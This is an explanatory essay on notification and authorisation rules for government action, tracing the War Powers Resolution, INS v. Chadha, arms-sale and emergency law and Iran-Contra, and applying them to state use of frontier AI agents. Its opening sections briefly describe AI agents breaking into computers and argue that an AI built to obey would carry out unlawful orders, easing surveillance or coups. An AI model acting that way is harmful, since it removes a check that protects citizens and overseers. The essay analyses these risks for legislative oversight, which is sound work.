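# Notification and authorisation rules for government use of frontier AI, and whether they can be avoided

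## What notification and authorisation rules are made of

A notification rule legally requires the executive branch of a government to tell a legislature, or some of its members, about an action before or after it happens. An authorisation rule requires the executive to get approval from a legislature, a court or an independent body before it acts or continues to act. Legislatures have written such rules mostly for war, spying, arms sales and public money. The best known is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires American presidents to report to Congress when they send troops into fighting abroad. Each rule has a trigger, meaning the facts that bring the duty into force, and a government that doesn't want to tell anyone will usually look at the trigger first.

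Lawmakers are now trying to apply the same kinds of rules to governments' use of frontier AI, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An AI agent is a model that someone has given a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the passwords to an account. It picks a step, takes it, reads the result and picks the next, and may continue for hours without anyone approving the individual steps. A chatbot can give a ministry bad advice, but an agent can also act on its own, for example by breaking into somebody's computer.

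Cyber attack is the clearest danger when governments use AI, because code spreads. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries without AI, and no Russian legislative body had reviewed its ability to spread by itself, as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. AI is also already close to decisions about lethal force. The head of US Central Command has said that his forces use AI tools to sift data in the war with Iran while humans decide on the use of force, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. On 23 September 2026, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported a letter from Democratic lawmakers who feared that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, and that faulty AI-assisted operations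 may have followed. No finding has yet confirmed their suspicion. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon has also set milestones for a four-star command for autonomous warfare.

Surveillance and the replacement of officials are less visible dangers. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes, and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use it only against its opponents. He also argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they can refuse unlawful orders and may be prosecuted for obeying them, whereas the threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system built to obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025)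 makes the same argument about police and armies, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) extends it to coups, which have needed many conspirators but might in future need only a few people with advanced AI. None of these arguments rests on experiments, but if they are even partly right, replacing officials with AI would remove a check within the executive that legislatures have never had to write into law.

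### What a legislature can demand

The mildest rule requires only a report after the action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a guide for American legislators, a reporting duty normally specifies who writes the report, when it is due, who receives it and what it must contain. Such a report can inform later decisions about funding or legislation, but it cannot stop the action it describes.

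Advance notice with a waiting period can, at least in principle, give legislators time to object privately or pass a law before the government acts. One U.S. federal statute bars certain intelligence programmes from starting until congressional leaders have received notice and 30 days have passed. The real length of a waiting period depends on what counts as a day, since some statutes count only days when Congress is in session. Drafters also choose how much the executive may do during the wait. If it may do everything, the rule is effectively just a reporting requirement.

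American law limits what Congress can do in the time a notice gives it. Congress used to write "legislative vetoes" into statutes, which let one chamber, or even a committee, vote to cancel an executive action. The House used one to reverse a decision sparing Jagdish Chadha from deportation. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a measure changing the legal rights of people outside Congress must pass both chambers and go to the president. So to block a president's plan, Congress must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

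Requiring approval reverses this arithmetic. The executive may not act until both chambers say yes, so either chamber can stop it by voting no or by not finding time to vote. O'Keefe wants this for AI. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", perhaps criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment, and ban AI from them by default, with standing exemptions for narrow systems and for testing. The president would then submit each proposed deployment with its test results, safeguards and list of authorised users, and Congress would vote on it as ordinary legislation. O'Keefe prefers this to detailed rules because nobody can foresee every design choice, and judging one finished system is easier. The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and has little technical expertise. O'Keefe concedes much of this and proposes a new congressional office of AI experts,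 which would help more with the lack of expertise than with the gridlock.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some scholars think requiring approval to use a power the executive already holds amounts to a legislative veto. A law that first withdraws the power and then grants it back case by case, as O'Keefe's would, looks constitutionally safer, though no court has ruled on such a scheme.

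The remaining demand bars spending until the executive meets a condition. Under a foreign aid provision of the U.S. Code, money for a project stops if documents about it have not arrived 35 days after a written request from a committee or Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress can also withhold money from something else that an official values. In December 2025 the House passed a defence bill that held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until two committees received unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats, according to Army Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025). Six months later senators were still asking for the footage. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next bill would have cut the travel money by three-quarters until the video and several overdue investigations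 arrived, according to Federal Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026).

A single statute can combine these demands. The intelligence provision with the 30-day wait also limits the use of funds.

### One rule in seven parts

Suppose a legislature requires the interior ministry to tell the security committee within 48 hours of letting an AI agent act on networks outside government. To work, the rule needs answers to seven questions, some of which that wording leaves open. The table gives an answer to each, alongside the answers from the closest real model, section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers sensitive military cyber operations.

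| Part | The invented rule | Section 395 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The interior ministry | The US armed forces |
| What act counts | Letting an AI agent act on networks outside government | An offensive or defensive cyber operation meant to affect a foreign terrorist organisation, or a country with which US forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities |
| Threshold | The agent can alter more than 1,000 machines | A medium or high rating on any of several measures, such as collateral effects or the chance of political retaliation, or the defence secretary's own decision |
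| Clock | 48 hours from switching the agent on | 48 hours after the operation |
| Recipients | The legislature's security committee | The armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers |
| Exceptions and waivers | Exercises on consenting networks; the minister may waive notice to protect life | Exercises with the consent of the nations affected; covert action, which has its own law |
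| Consequence of breach | None stated | None stated |

Each part offers a way out.

**Another actor.** If the ministry hires a company whose staff run the agent from the company's own servers, the rule doesn't apply, because it binds only the ministry and the ministry hasn't switched the agent on. The ministry could also use an ally or another department. An overseer's remit may likewise cover only some actors. Malik and colleagues note that the German parliamentary committee for the secret services has no remit over the army's cyber forces, so it can't oversee what the army does with an agent.

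**A renamed act.** The ministry logs the agent's work as "security research". In *The Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of some operations that the military classes as preparation of the environment, meaning work in foreign networks ahead of a conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition, so this conclusion may not hold for the present text. But the same method can be used wherever a duty to notify depends on a category, because the official who chooses the category decides whether anyone is notified.

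**Splitting** a system or a payment can keep each part below a threshold. Ten agents with access to 900 machines each stay under a limit of 1,000 that a single agent with access to 9,000 would cross. A U.S. foreign aid provision, *22 USC 23941*, requires extra detail when a transfer exceeds $1 million and the country's total for the year is also more than $5 million over plan. Two transfers of $900,000 would avoid this requirement, while one of $1.8 million would trigger it if the country's total were also that far over plan. Splitting need not be deliberate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six surveillance, policing and military systems based on public documents, found that fragmented systems escape oversight because they are decentralised.

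Section 395 uses a different kind of threshold, based on ratings. If the Pentagon's own staff rate an operation "low" on every measure, no notice is required, though the secretary can choose to send one.

**Late notice.** Congress once required notice of sensitive military operations merely "following such operation". An amendment note in the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016) records that it then inserted "no later than 48 hours". Section 395 counts those hours from after the operation. That works for a raid, but if an AI agent sits in a foreign network for a year, a lawyer could argue that the operation is not over and the 48 hours have not begun. Administrative delay can also make notice late. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) reported that the Pentagon office in charge of reports to Congress took as long as three to six months just to identify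 and assign its reporting duties. New requirements had grown from 513 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in 2020. A notice about AI would go through the same process unless its drafters exempted it.

**Notice to very few.** The ministry briefs only the committee's chair, who may tell no one. American covert action law similarly lets the president, in extraordinary circumstances, limit the first notice to eight senior members of Congress. Elsewhere, the law bars the natural recipient from examining live operations. Malik and colleagues read the statutes behind six oversight bodies and concluded that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive prompt notice of a particular autonomous cyber deployment. Britain's committee may examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing one. Australia's may not review particular operations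 at all. Malik and colleagues coded the statutes themselves and checked their coding with three runs of a language model, without a second human coder, but the British and Australian bars appear in the text of the statutes.

A **waiver** lets an official set aside the rule, as when the minister signs a paper stating that notice would endanger life. Under *22 USC 2706* of the U.S. Code, the secretary of state can waive a duty to notify Congress about moving funds, on the secretary's own determination. Waivers exist for emergencies, when a rule without one may push officials into breaking it. They can also leave the rule with little effect. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, reports that Congress passed sanctions on Russia in September 2026 after long debate, and that President Trump had since issued a waiver in Moscow's favour.

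**No penalty.** The ministry can say nothing, because neither the invented rule nor section 395 penalises silence. O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for officials who wilfully deploy AI without approval and for vendors who wilfully help them. War on the Rocks is more pessimistic, arguing that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive and can use only funding, oversight and impeachment. This slightly overstates the problem, because Congress has sometimes given itself or its auditor a statutory right to sue. The plaintiff must still show a concrete injury that a court could repair, and other doctrines may keep the case out of court.

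### Avoidance and breach

Some of these moves are lawful. Avoidance means keeping the trigger from becoming true, or using an exception in the rule. Breach means that the trigger is true and the notice is missing, late or sent to the wrong people. Hiring the company is avoidance if the rule names only the ministry. Using a waiver is also avoidance if the minister has honestly met its conditions, as is splitting a deployment, unless the rule counts related deployments together. Giving notice on the third day is breach. The missing penalty is neither avoidance nor breach, but it weakens the deterrent against breach.

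Avoiding a rule and breaking it need different remedies. Heavier penalties do nothing to prevent avoidance, because no rule has been broken. A better definition does little to stop a ministry that already ignores the current one.

Renaming an activity to avoid the duty is the hard case. If an agent labelled "research" is in fact altering outside machines above the threshold, failing to notify is a breach, whatever is recorded in the log. But where the definition is loose, both sides have an argument, and the executive's lawyers get to settle it first and in secret. The problem is worse when the duty depends on an official determination. Malik and colleagues propose notice within 72 hours for autonomous cyber operations, and they admit that an executive could escape a duty of that sort by never making the internal finding that triggers it. They would therefore attach the duty to the decision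 to authorise the deployment, which someone has to make if the agent is to run at all.

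## The first modern rules, 1973 to 1983: war, arms sales and emergencies

Between 1973 and 1976 Congress passed three statutes that still shape American notification law. The War Powers Resolution covers sending troops into danger, the Arms Export Control Act covers weapons sales to other countries, and the National Emergencies Act covers the extra powers a president gains by declaring an emergency. Each required the president to tell Congress what he was doing, and let a majority of both chambers stop him by a vote he could not veto. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 undercut Congress's power to stop him this way. The War Powers Resolution was also weak from the start because its main deadline depends on a word that Congress left undefined.

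### What the War Powers Resolution requires

Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto. Bridgeman (2020) recounts that American involvement in Vietnam had begun with presidents sending military "advisers" on their own authority, and had come to include a bombing campaign in Cambodia that the government hid from Congress. Bridgeman's study, *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, covers the unclassified reports that presidents had filed under the law by the end of 2019.

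Under section 3, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, which leaves the president to judge what is possible. The firmer duty is in section 4(a). Unless Congress has declared war, the president must send a written report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours of American forces entering one of three situations:

1. hostilities, or circumstances that clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities;
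2. the territory, airspace or waters of a foreign country "while equipped for combat", except for supply, replacement, repair or training;
3. a foreign country that already has combat-equipped American forces, in numbers that "substantially enlarge" them.

For all three, the president must explain why he sent the forces, what legal authority he had to send them, and how large and long he expects the involvement to be.

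Only the first trigger leads to a deadline. Under section 5(b), the president must end the use of the forces within 60 days of a hostilities report unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorised the operation or extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The report may come two days after the fighting starts, so the limit is usually 62 days from the start of the fighting. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the safety of the troops requires it while he withdraws them, so he can't honestly use the extension to carry on fighting.

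On paper this is a strong rule, because the president must stop if Congress does nothing. The rest of the text limits the president's power to start hostilities to cases where Congress has authorised them or someone has attacked the United States or its forces, and it disclaims any grant of new authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) points out that these provisions fit badly with some readers' view that the president may fight anyone for 60 days for any reason.

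Section 5(c) allows the two chambers of Congress to order forces out of unauthorised hostilities at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which never goes to the president. Section 7 adds a timetable so that party leaders can't stop the proposal from reaching a vote. A committee has 15 days to report it, and the chamber then has three days to vote, unless the chamber decides otherwise.

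### Keeping the clock from starting

A president can't avoid the 60-day limit simply by not reporting, because the 60 days then run from the date on which the report was due. But someone still has to establish that the forces entered hostilities, rather than just entering a foreign country equipped for combat, and the reports seldom settle this. Presidents usually write that they are reporting "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" and don't say which trigger applies. As Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, administrations have sometimes argued afterwards that such a report came under one of the other two triggers, so the 60 days never began. The wording also lets a president provide the information without conceding that the law binds him.

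New York University's War Powers Resolution Reporting Project, in its *Methodology*, counted more than 120 unclassified 48-hour reports by 24 July 2025. The project has since listed at least five from 2026, four of them about Iran. Totals that include the six-monthly updates on continuing operations are higher, since presidents had sent more than 80 of those by March 2025. Only one of the 105 reports that Bridgeman studied named section 4(a)(1). President Ford sent it in May 1975 about the rescue of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. That operation ended within days, well before the deadline.

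For the other reports, Bridgeman's researchers had to infer the trigger from the text. They judged that 38 of the 105 described actual or imminent hostilities. They followed the executive branch's narrow reading of "hostilities" as far as they could, so a broader reading would probably produce a higher number. In 17 of the 38 cases, the fighting lasted no more than a day or two. A deadline might have mattered in the other 21, but in 19 of those the president said only that the forces would stay until they had finished the mission. Congress could hardly tell from those reports whether the president expected to meet the deadline. The next report is not due until six months after the first, which is about four months after the deadline.

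Because the resolution doesn't define "hostilities", it is also unclear when the clock stops. The House committee that sent the bill to the floor in 1973 wrote that hostilities included a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" but where there was a clear danger of armed conflict. According to the War Powers Resolution Reporting Project, the executive branch maintains that hostilities occur only when American and enemy forces exchange fire. Under the executive branch's definition, the clock can stop whenever the two sides stop firing.

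The Reagan administration showed how useful this could be during the war between Iran and Iraq. In 1987 and 1988, the US Navy protected Kuwaiti oil tankers sailing under the American flag and clashed repeatedly with Iranian forces. Bridgeman counts six reports to Congress between 24 September 1987 and 14 July 1988. In each of the last three, the president wrote that he regarded the incident as closed, or something similar. If each clash was a separate event, it had its own 60-day limit, and the navy could stay in the Gulf for most of a year without reaching a deadline. Critics call this salami slicing. The Biden administration used the argument for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the Trump administration has used a version of it in the 2026 war with Iran.

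Some military incidents are separate, and a rescue in March shouldn't use up the time available for a different rescue in June. But the Resolution has no test for when related incidents count as one operation, so the government running the operation decides for itself.

A president can also rely on an old authorisation. In August 2014, President Obama reported air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, and five more reports followed within seven weeks. In the last of them, on 23 September, he relied on the authorisation that Congress had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the Islamic State group didn't exist under that name in 2001. The 60 days would have run out in early October. Bridgeman raises the possibility that the time limit, which was meant to make presidents ask Congress for approval, gave the administration a reason to stretch the older law instead.

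The reports are still useful. Presidents of both parties have mostly filed them, including presidents who thought other parts of the law unconstitutional, and Congress has learned of many deployments this way. Congress also authorised the large wars of 1991, 2001 and 2003. Bridgeman notes that the clock may have deterred presidents from starting big wars alone, but that her data can't separate this from other explanations. The Iran war, which Congress never authorised, is evidence against such a deterrent effect. In 2023 Congress also required reports on any unauthorised incident in which American forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity". These reports give Congress some of the information it lacked, but filing one doesn't start the clock.

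### INS v. Chadha and the two-thirds problem

Section 5(c) of the Resolution was meant to make arguments about the clock less important. If a president claimed that the deadline didn't apply, a simple majority in each chamber could still order the troops home. *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the deportation case introduced earlier, put that power in serious doubt.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge, using power that Congress had delegated to the attorney general, suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause. In December 1975 the House used a legislative veto to cancel his suspension and five others, without a recorded vote. The Supreme Court treated the cancellation as legislation, which the House could not enact without the Senate and the president. The majority reached this conclusion even though the veto was convenient and presidents had signed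 many laws containing it.

Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that Congress had put legislative vetoes into nearly 200 statutes, including the War Powers Resolution. He argued that modern government needs Congress to delegate broad powers, and that the veto let Congress do so without losing control. Without it, Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or delegate power without keeping control over its use. The later history of these statutes makes me think he had a point, whatever the merits of the majority's constitutional argument.

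A concurrent resolution passes both chambers, so its only defect under *Chadha* is that it never goes to the president. But within weeks the Supreme Court affirmed a lower court's ruling against a legislative veto that required both chambers, which suggests that skipping the president is enough to make a veto invalid. The best counterargument is that Congress in *Chadha* was supervising a power it had given away, whereas the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress itself. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* reports that the legal scholar Michael Glennon has argued that the Court could distinguish the War Powers Resolution on such grounds. The article agrees with the aim but considers the Court unlikely to do so soon.

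Congress responded in 1983 by creating a fast route through the Senate, but not the House, for joint resolutions ordering the removal of forces. The president can veto these resolutions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), the first to pass the Senate by this route concerned Yemen and passed in December 2018. Both chambers passed another Yemen resolution the following spring, but President Trump vetoed it and the Senate failed to override the veto.

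Under the 1973 design, a president needed majority support in at least one chamber to continue an unauthorised war. Now the president needs the support of only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto.

For more than four decades after *Chadha*, it was uncertain what would happen if both chambers used section 5(c) anyway. They did so in June 2026, when the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House resolution directing the president to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) reports that the resolution's sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, called it binding. The White House's position, set out that day in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), was that such resolutions were unconstitutional legislative vetoes under *Chadha* and that there were no hostilities left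 to end. American bombing later resumed. In November, the Senate rejected another such resolution by 48 votes to 51. Senator Thom Tillis, who had supported an earlier measure, told CBS News that this one was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

Congress can get round the veto by withholding money, because a president needs it to pass spending bills. It ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by forbidding further spending on it. The National Security Powers Act, a Senate bill from 2021, would automatically ban spending on unauthorised hostilities, with a short exception for self-defence. It would also define "hostilities" and cut the 60-day limit to 20 days. Just Security favours this approach partly because federal law already makes it illegal for officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. But the bill would need the signature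 of a president willing to give up the advantage, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to become law.

### Arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive to formally notify Congress of a large weapons sale and then wait before concluding it or issuing the export licence. In 2019 the main thresholds for most countries were $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other defence articles and services, and the wait was 30 calendar days. For NATO members and a few close partners, the thresholds were $25 million and $100 million, and the wait was 15 days.

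During the wait, Congress can pass a resolution against the sale. The original law allowed a concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 1986 both chambers voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the required two-thirds.

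The informal stage before formal notice has often mattered more. By custom, the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees and usually waits while they raise objections. Senator Robert Menendez used this custom in 2018 to hold up precision-guided munitions for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose forces were bombing Yemen, though no statute required the department to respect his hold.

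The statute also has an emergency exception, which waives the waiting period if the president states that an emergency requires the sale in the interest of national security and gives Congress a detailed justification. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited threats from Iran and used the exception for 22 transfers, worth about $8.1 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both chambers passed resolutions against some of the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate again failed to override.

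The State Department's inspector general reviewed the episode in 2020 and concluded that the department had met the legal requirements for an emergency certification. The inspector general did not judge whether a real emergency existed, because the Act doesn't define one. The certification was avoidance in the sense used above, since the executive had used an exception on the terms Congress wrote. The same review found that the department had approved thousands of transfers to two controversial customers, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, that needed no formal notice because they fell below the notification thresholds. The number alone doesn't prove that anyone split up orders to avoid Congress, since armed forces buy many spare parts and small items.

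Later administrations kept using the exception. Secretary of State Antony Blinken invoked it twice in December 2023 to send ammunition to Israel, and his successor, Marco Rubio, invoked it in March 2025 for about $4 billion in military assistance to Israel.

### Emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the simplest example of what *Chadha* changed. Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to special powers in more than a hundred statutes. Under the Act he must send the declaration to Congress immediately and specify which powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and each chamber is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

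Emergencies have proved easy to renew, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, but in 1985 Congress changed the requirement to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had given him less money for it than he wanted. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds needed. The emergency continued even though Trump had notified Congress as required and Congress had opposed it.

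### Why courts have mostly stayed out

When Congress can't assemble a two-thirds majority, it has not been able to rely on the courts to enforce the War Powers Resolution. Anderson reports that courts have dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit, including suits over Kosovo and Libya, without deciding whether the president broke the law. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, argues that the courts' retreat and Congress's long silence have let presidents usurp the power to declare war.

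Judges have most often relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the elected branches, either because the Constitution assigns the matter to those branches or because no workable legal standard exists. The Supreme Court has never applied the doctrine to the War Powers Resolution. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a case from another area of foreign affairs, it held that deciding whether a president has violated a statute is ordinary work for judges. Anderson thinks this considerably weakens the political question objection, at least for claims that the president broke the 60-day limit.

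Some courts have also said that they might step in if Congress and the president reached an impasse, but that a few unhappy legislators don't amount to one. The June 2026 resolution might therefore matter in court even if it can't bind the president, because it put both chambers on record against the war. Congress can easily undercut that record by funding the military, since members find it hard to refuse money to troops who are already fighting, and some judges have treated such funding as a sign that Congress accepts the operation.

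Standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury, remains an obstacle. The Supreme Court generally holds that individual legislators can't sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. A majority of a chamber might have a better chance if it argued that it would have voted against the war had the president asked, though Anderson doesn't consider even that case secure. Soldiers sent to fight have the clearest injury, and courts let some of them sue during the Vietnam War. But the military can end a soldier's case by reassigning him, and a professional soldier may not want to sue his employer.

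Anderson is less pessimistic than Ruhl about the consequences. He argues that even a small risk of losing in court, combined with the need for money from Congress, makes presidents adjust their operations and produce legal arguments rather than ignore the Resolution. Presidents do behave this way, though ordinary political caution could explain much of it. The effect is also modest compared with the law's aim of ending unauthorised wars after 60 days.

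A new lawsuit asks a federal court in Washington to declare the Iran war unconstitutional. NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, filed it in September 2026, relying on harm to its members' relatives in Iran, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. The group did not initially ask the judge to halt the fighting. Eight Iranian civilians who had lost family members joined the suit in November, and the plaintiffs have since asked for an expedited ruling without a trial, as Common Dreams reports in *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*.

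## Covert action and the Iran-Contra affair, 1974 to 1991

Covert action means trying to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role, for example by arming rebels or paying a political party. If the secrecy holds, legislators can't learn about it from the press, so they depend on the government to tell them. Until the 1970s the CIA briefed a few senior members of Congress informally, and a president could deny having approved an operation that went wrong. In December 1974 Congress tried to end both practices with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, until the president found that each operation was important to national security. This determination is called a finding. The president also had to report each operation to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion".

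The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 applied only to the CIA and didn't require the president's findings to be in writing. The "appropriate committees" it referred to came to number eight, which the executive thought too many to keep a secret. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number to two, the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. It also required every agency or other "entity" involved in intelligence activities to keep them informed, including about significant activities still in planning. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders. The Act also allowed for cases with no advance notice. The president then had to explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the Act didn't define as a number of days.

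### Arming the Contras

In 1981 President Reagan approved CIA support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress restricted this support through a series of spending provisions known as the Boland Amendment, after the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The 1982 version barred the CIA and the Department of Defense from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The administration answered that its purpose was to stop Nicaragua from arming rebels in El Salvador, and it continued the support. In October 1984 Congress therefore banned any spending that had the effect of directly or indirectly supporting military operations in Nicaragua. The ban covered funds available to the CIA, the Department of Defense and any other agency or entity involved in intelligence activities.

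This made the government's stated purpose irrelevant, but the ban still depended on who spent the money and whose money it was. The staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that advises the president on foreign policy, took over supplying the Contras. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, was chiefly responsible. He worked with Richard Secord, a retired general whose private companies bought weapons and flew them to the Contras. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, and the Sultan of Brunei gave $10 million that never reached the Contras because someone had mixed up two digits of a Swiss account number.

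A lawyer on the president's Intelligence Oversight Board advised in 1985 that the ban didn't cover the Council's staff. The text named the CIA and the Department of Defense but not the Council. But Reagan's own executive order on intelligence made the Council the highest body directing covert action. It's hard to see how its staff could run a secret war without being "involved in intelligence activities", so they probably breached the ban.

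The administration had a better argument about the Saudi money. The ban applied to funds available to American agencies, and a foreign gift paid into a Contra leader's bank account was arguably never available to them. Critics replied that Congress's control of spending means little if a president can ask foreign rulers for money that Congress has refused. Their objection is a good reason to write a stricter law, but it doesn't show that the gift broke the existing one.

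### Missiles for Iran

In August and September 1985, Israel, with White House approval, sent Iran about 500 American-made anti-tank missiles. The administration hoped Iran would help free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. In November an airline controlled by the CIA carried 18 anti-aircraft missiles from Israel to Iran, although Reagan had signed no finding. The CIA's deputy director insisted on one afterwards, and on 5 December Reagan signed a finding meant to approve what the agency had already done. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, tore up the signed copy a year later.

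The CIA's part in the November shipment broke Hughes-Ryan, which barred the spending until the president had made a finding. A defender could argue that Reagan had approved the shipment orally and that the law didn't require a written finding, but an oral finding is hard to prove. Reagan told a commission of inquiry first that he had approved the earlier Israeli shipments in advance, then that he hadn't, and finally that he couldn't remember.

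On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a new finding that authorised further missile transfers and told the CIA director, William Casey, not to inform Congress. The committees learned of the sales nearly ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. In the meantime, reportedly several months after the Iran finding (Congressional Research Service, 2006), Casey had signed an agreement promising the Senate committee advance notice whenever an operation first supplied significant military equipment.

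North's group charged Iran far more for the missiles than the CIA had paid the Department of Defense, and spent about $3.8 million of the profit on the Contras. This diversion was harder to defend than the Saudi gift. The missiles had belonged to the United States, so the profit arguably did too, and no finding covered its use in Nicaragua.

The Boland Amendment and the notice rules carried no criminal penalties, so no one went to prison for breaking them. An independent prosecutor charged North with a conspiracy that included the diversion, but had to drop the charge when the administration refused to release classified material. Juries convicted North and Poindexter of other crimes, including obstructing Congress. Appeal courts set those convictions aside because testimony the two men gave to Congress under immunity might have influenced the trials.

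### The meaning of "timely"

The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) defended the president's decision not to tell Congress about the Iran operation for months. In it, Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper argued that the Constitution gives the president the leading role in foreign affairs, and that secret diplomacy and intelligence are central to that role. He reasoned that a law restricting this role might be unconstitutional, so lawyers should resolve any ambiguity in the president's favour, and he considered "timely" ambiguous. He also argued that if secrecy justifies silence before an operation, it usually justifies silence until the operation ends. He concluded that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion to choose the right moment".

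Cooper also argued that several operations may be related closely enough to form a single undertaking, so notice of the first can wait until the last is over. Within two years the same administration did the opposite with its clashes with Iran in the Gulf. It treated each clash as separate, which kept it from reaching the 60-day deadline.

Cooper's opinion had other weaknesses. He admitted in a footnote that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not surveyed the arguments on both sides. His summary of the facts didn't mention the Contras, although the attorney general had announced the diversion of funds to them three weeks earlier. The evidence about what Congress had wanted in 1980 was also mixed. President Carter's CIA director had told the Senate that the executive should generally tell Congress about long-running activities when they began. Cooper replied correctly that "generally"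 allowed exceptions, but his reading let the president delay notice for as long as he liked.

His reading also defeated much of the purpose of notice, because the committees can't usefully advise a president about an operation that has finished. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 2834* (1990) explains that advance notice exists mainly so that the committees can give the president advice, since covert action gets no public debate.

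In 1988 the Senate passed a bill to replace "timely" with a limit of 48 hours, but the bill never reached the House floor. In 1989 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the new president, George H. W. Bush, to reject Cooper's opinion, according to a conference report the committee later published online (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024). Bush said that in the rare cases when he gave no advance notice, he expected to inform Congress "within a few days", and that if he waited longer he would rely on his constitutional powers. Congress accepted this assurance and kept the word "timely".

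### The veto of 1990

In October 1990 both chambers of Congress passed a bill that would have expanded the definition of covert action to include any request by an American agency for a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action on behalf of the United States. The president would have needed a finding, and would normally have had to notify Congress, before an official could ask an ally to arm rebels for Washington. House and Senate negotiators wanted an operation run through another country to get the same review as one run by the CIA.

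The administration had said that Bush would sign the bill, but on 30 November he used a pocket veto, which means that he left the bill unsigned while Congress was out of session and could not override him. In his memorandum, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), Bush objected mainly to the sentence about requests. He argued that nobody could tell which conversations would count as a "request". He said that diplomats might have to report to Congress before expressing certain views to a foreign government, and that some governments might refuse to discuss sensitive subjects at all.

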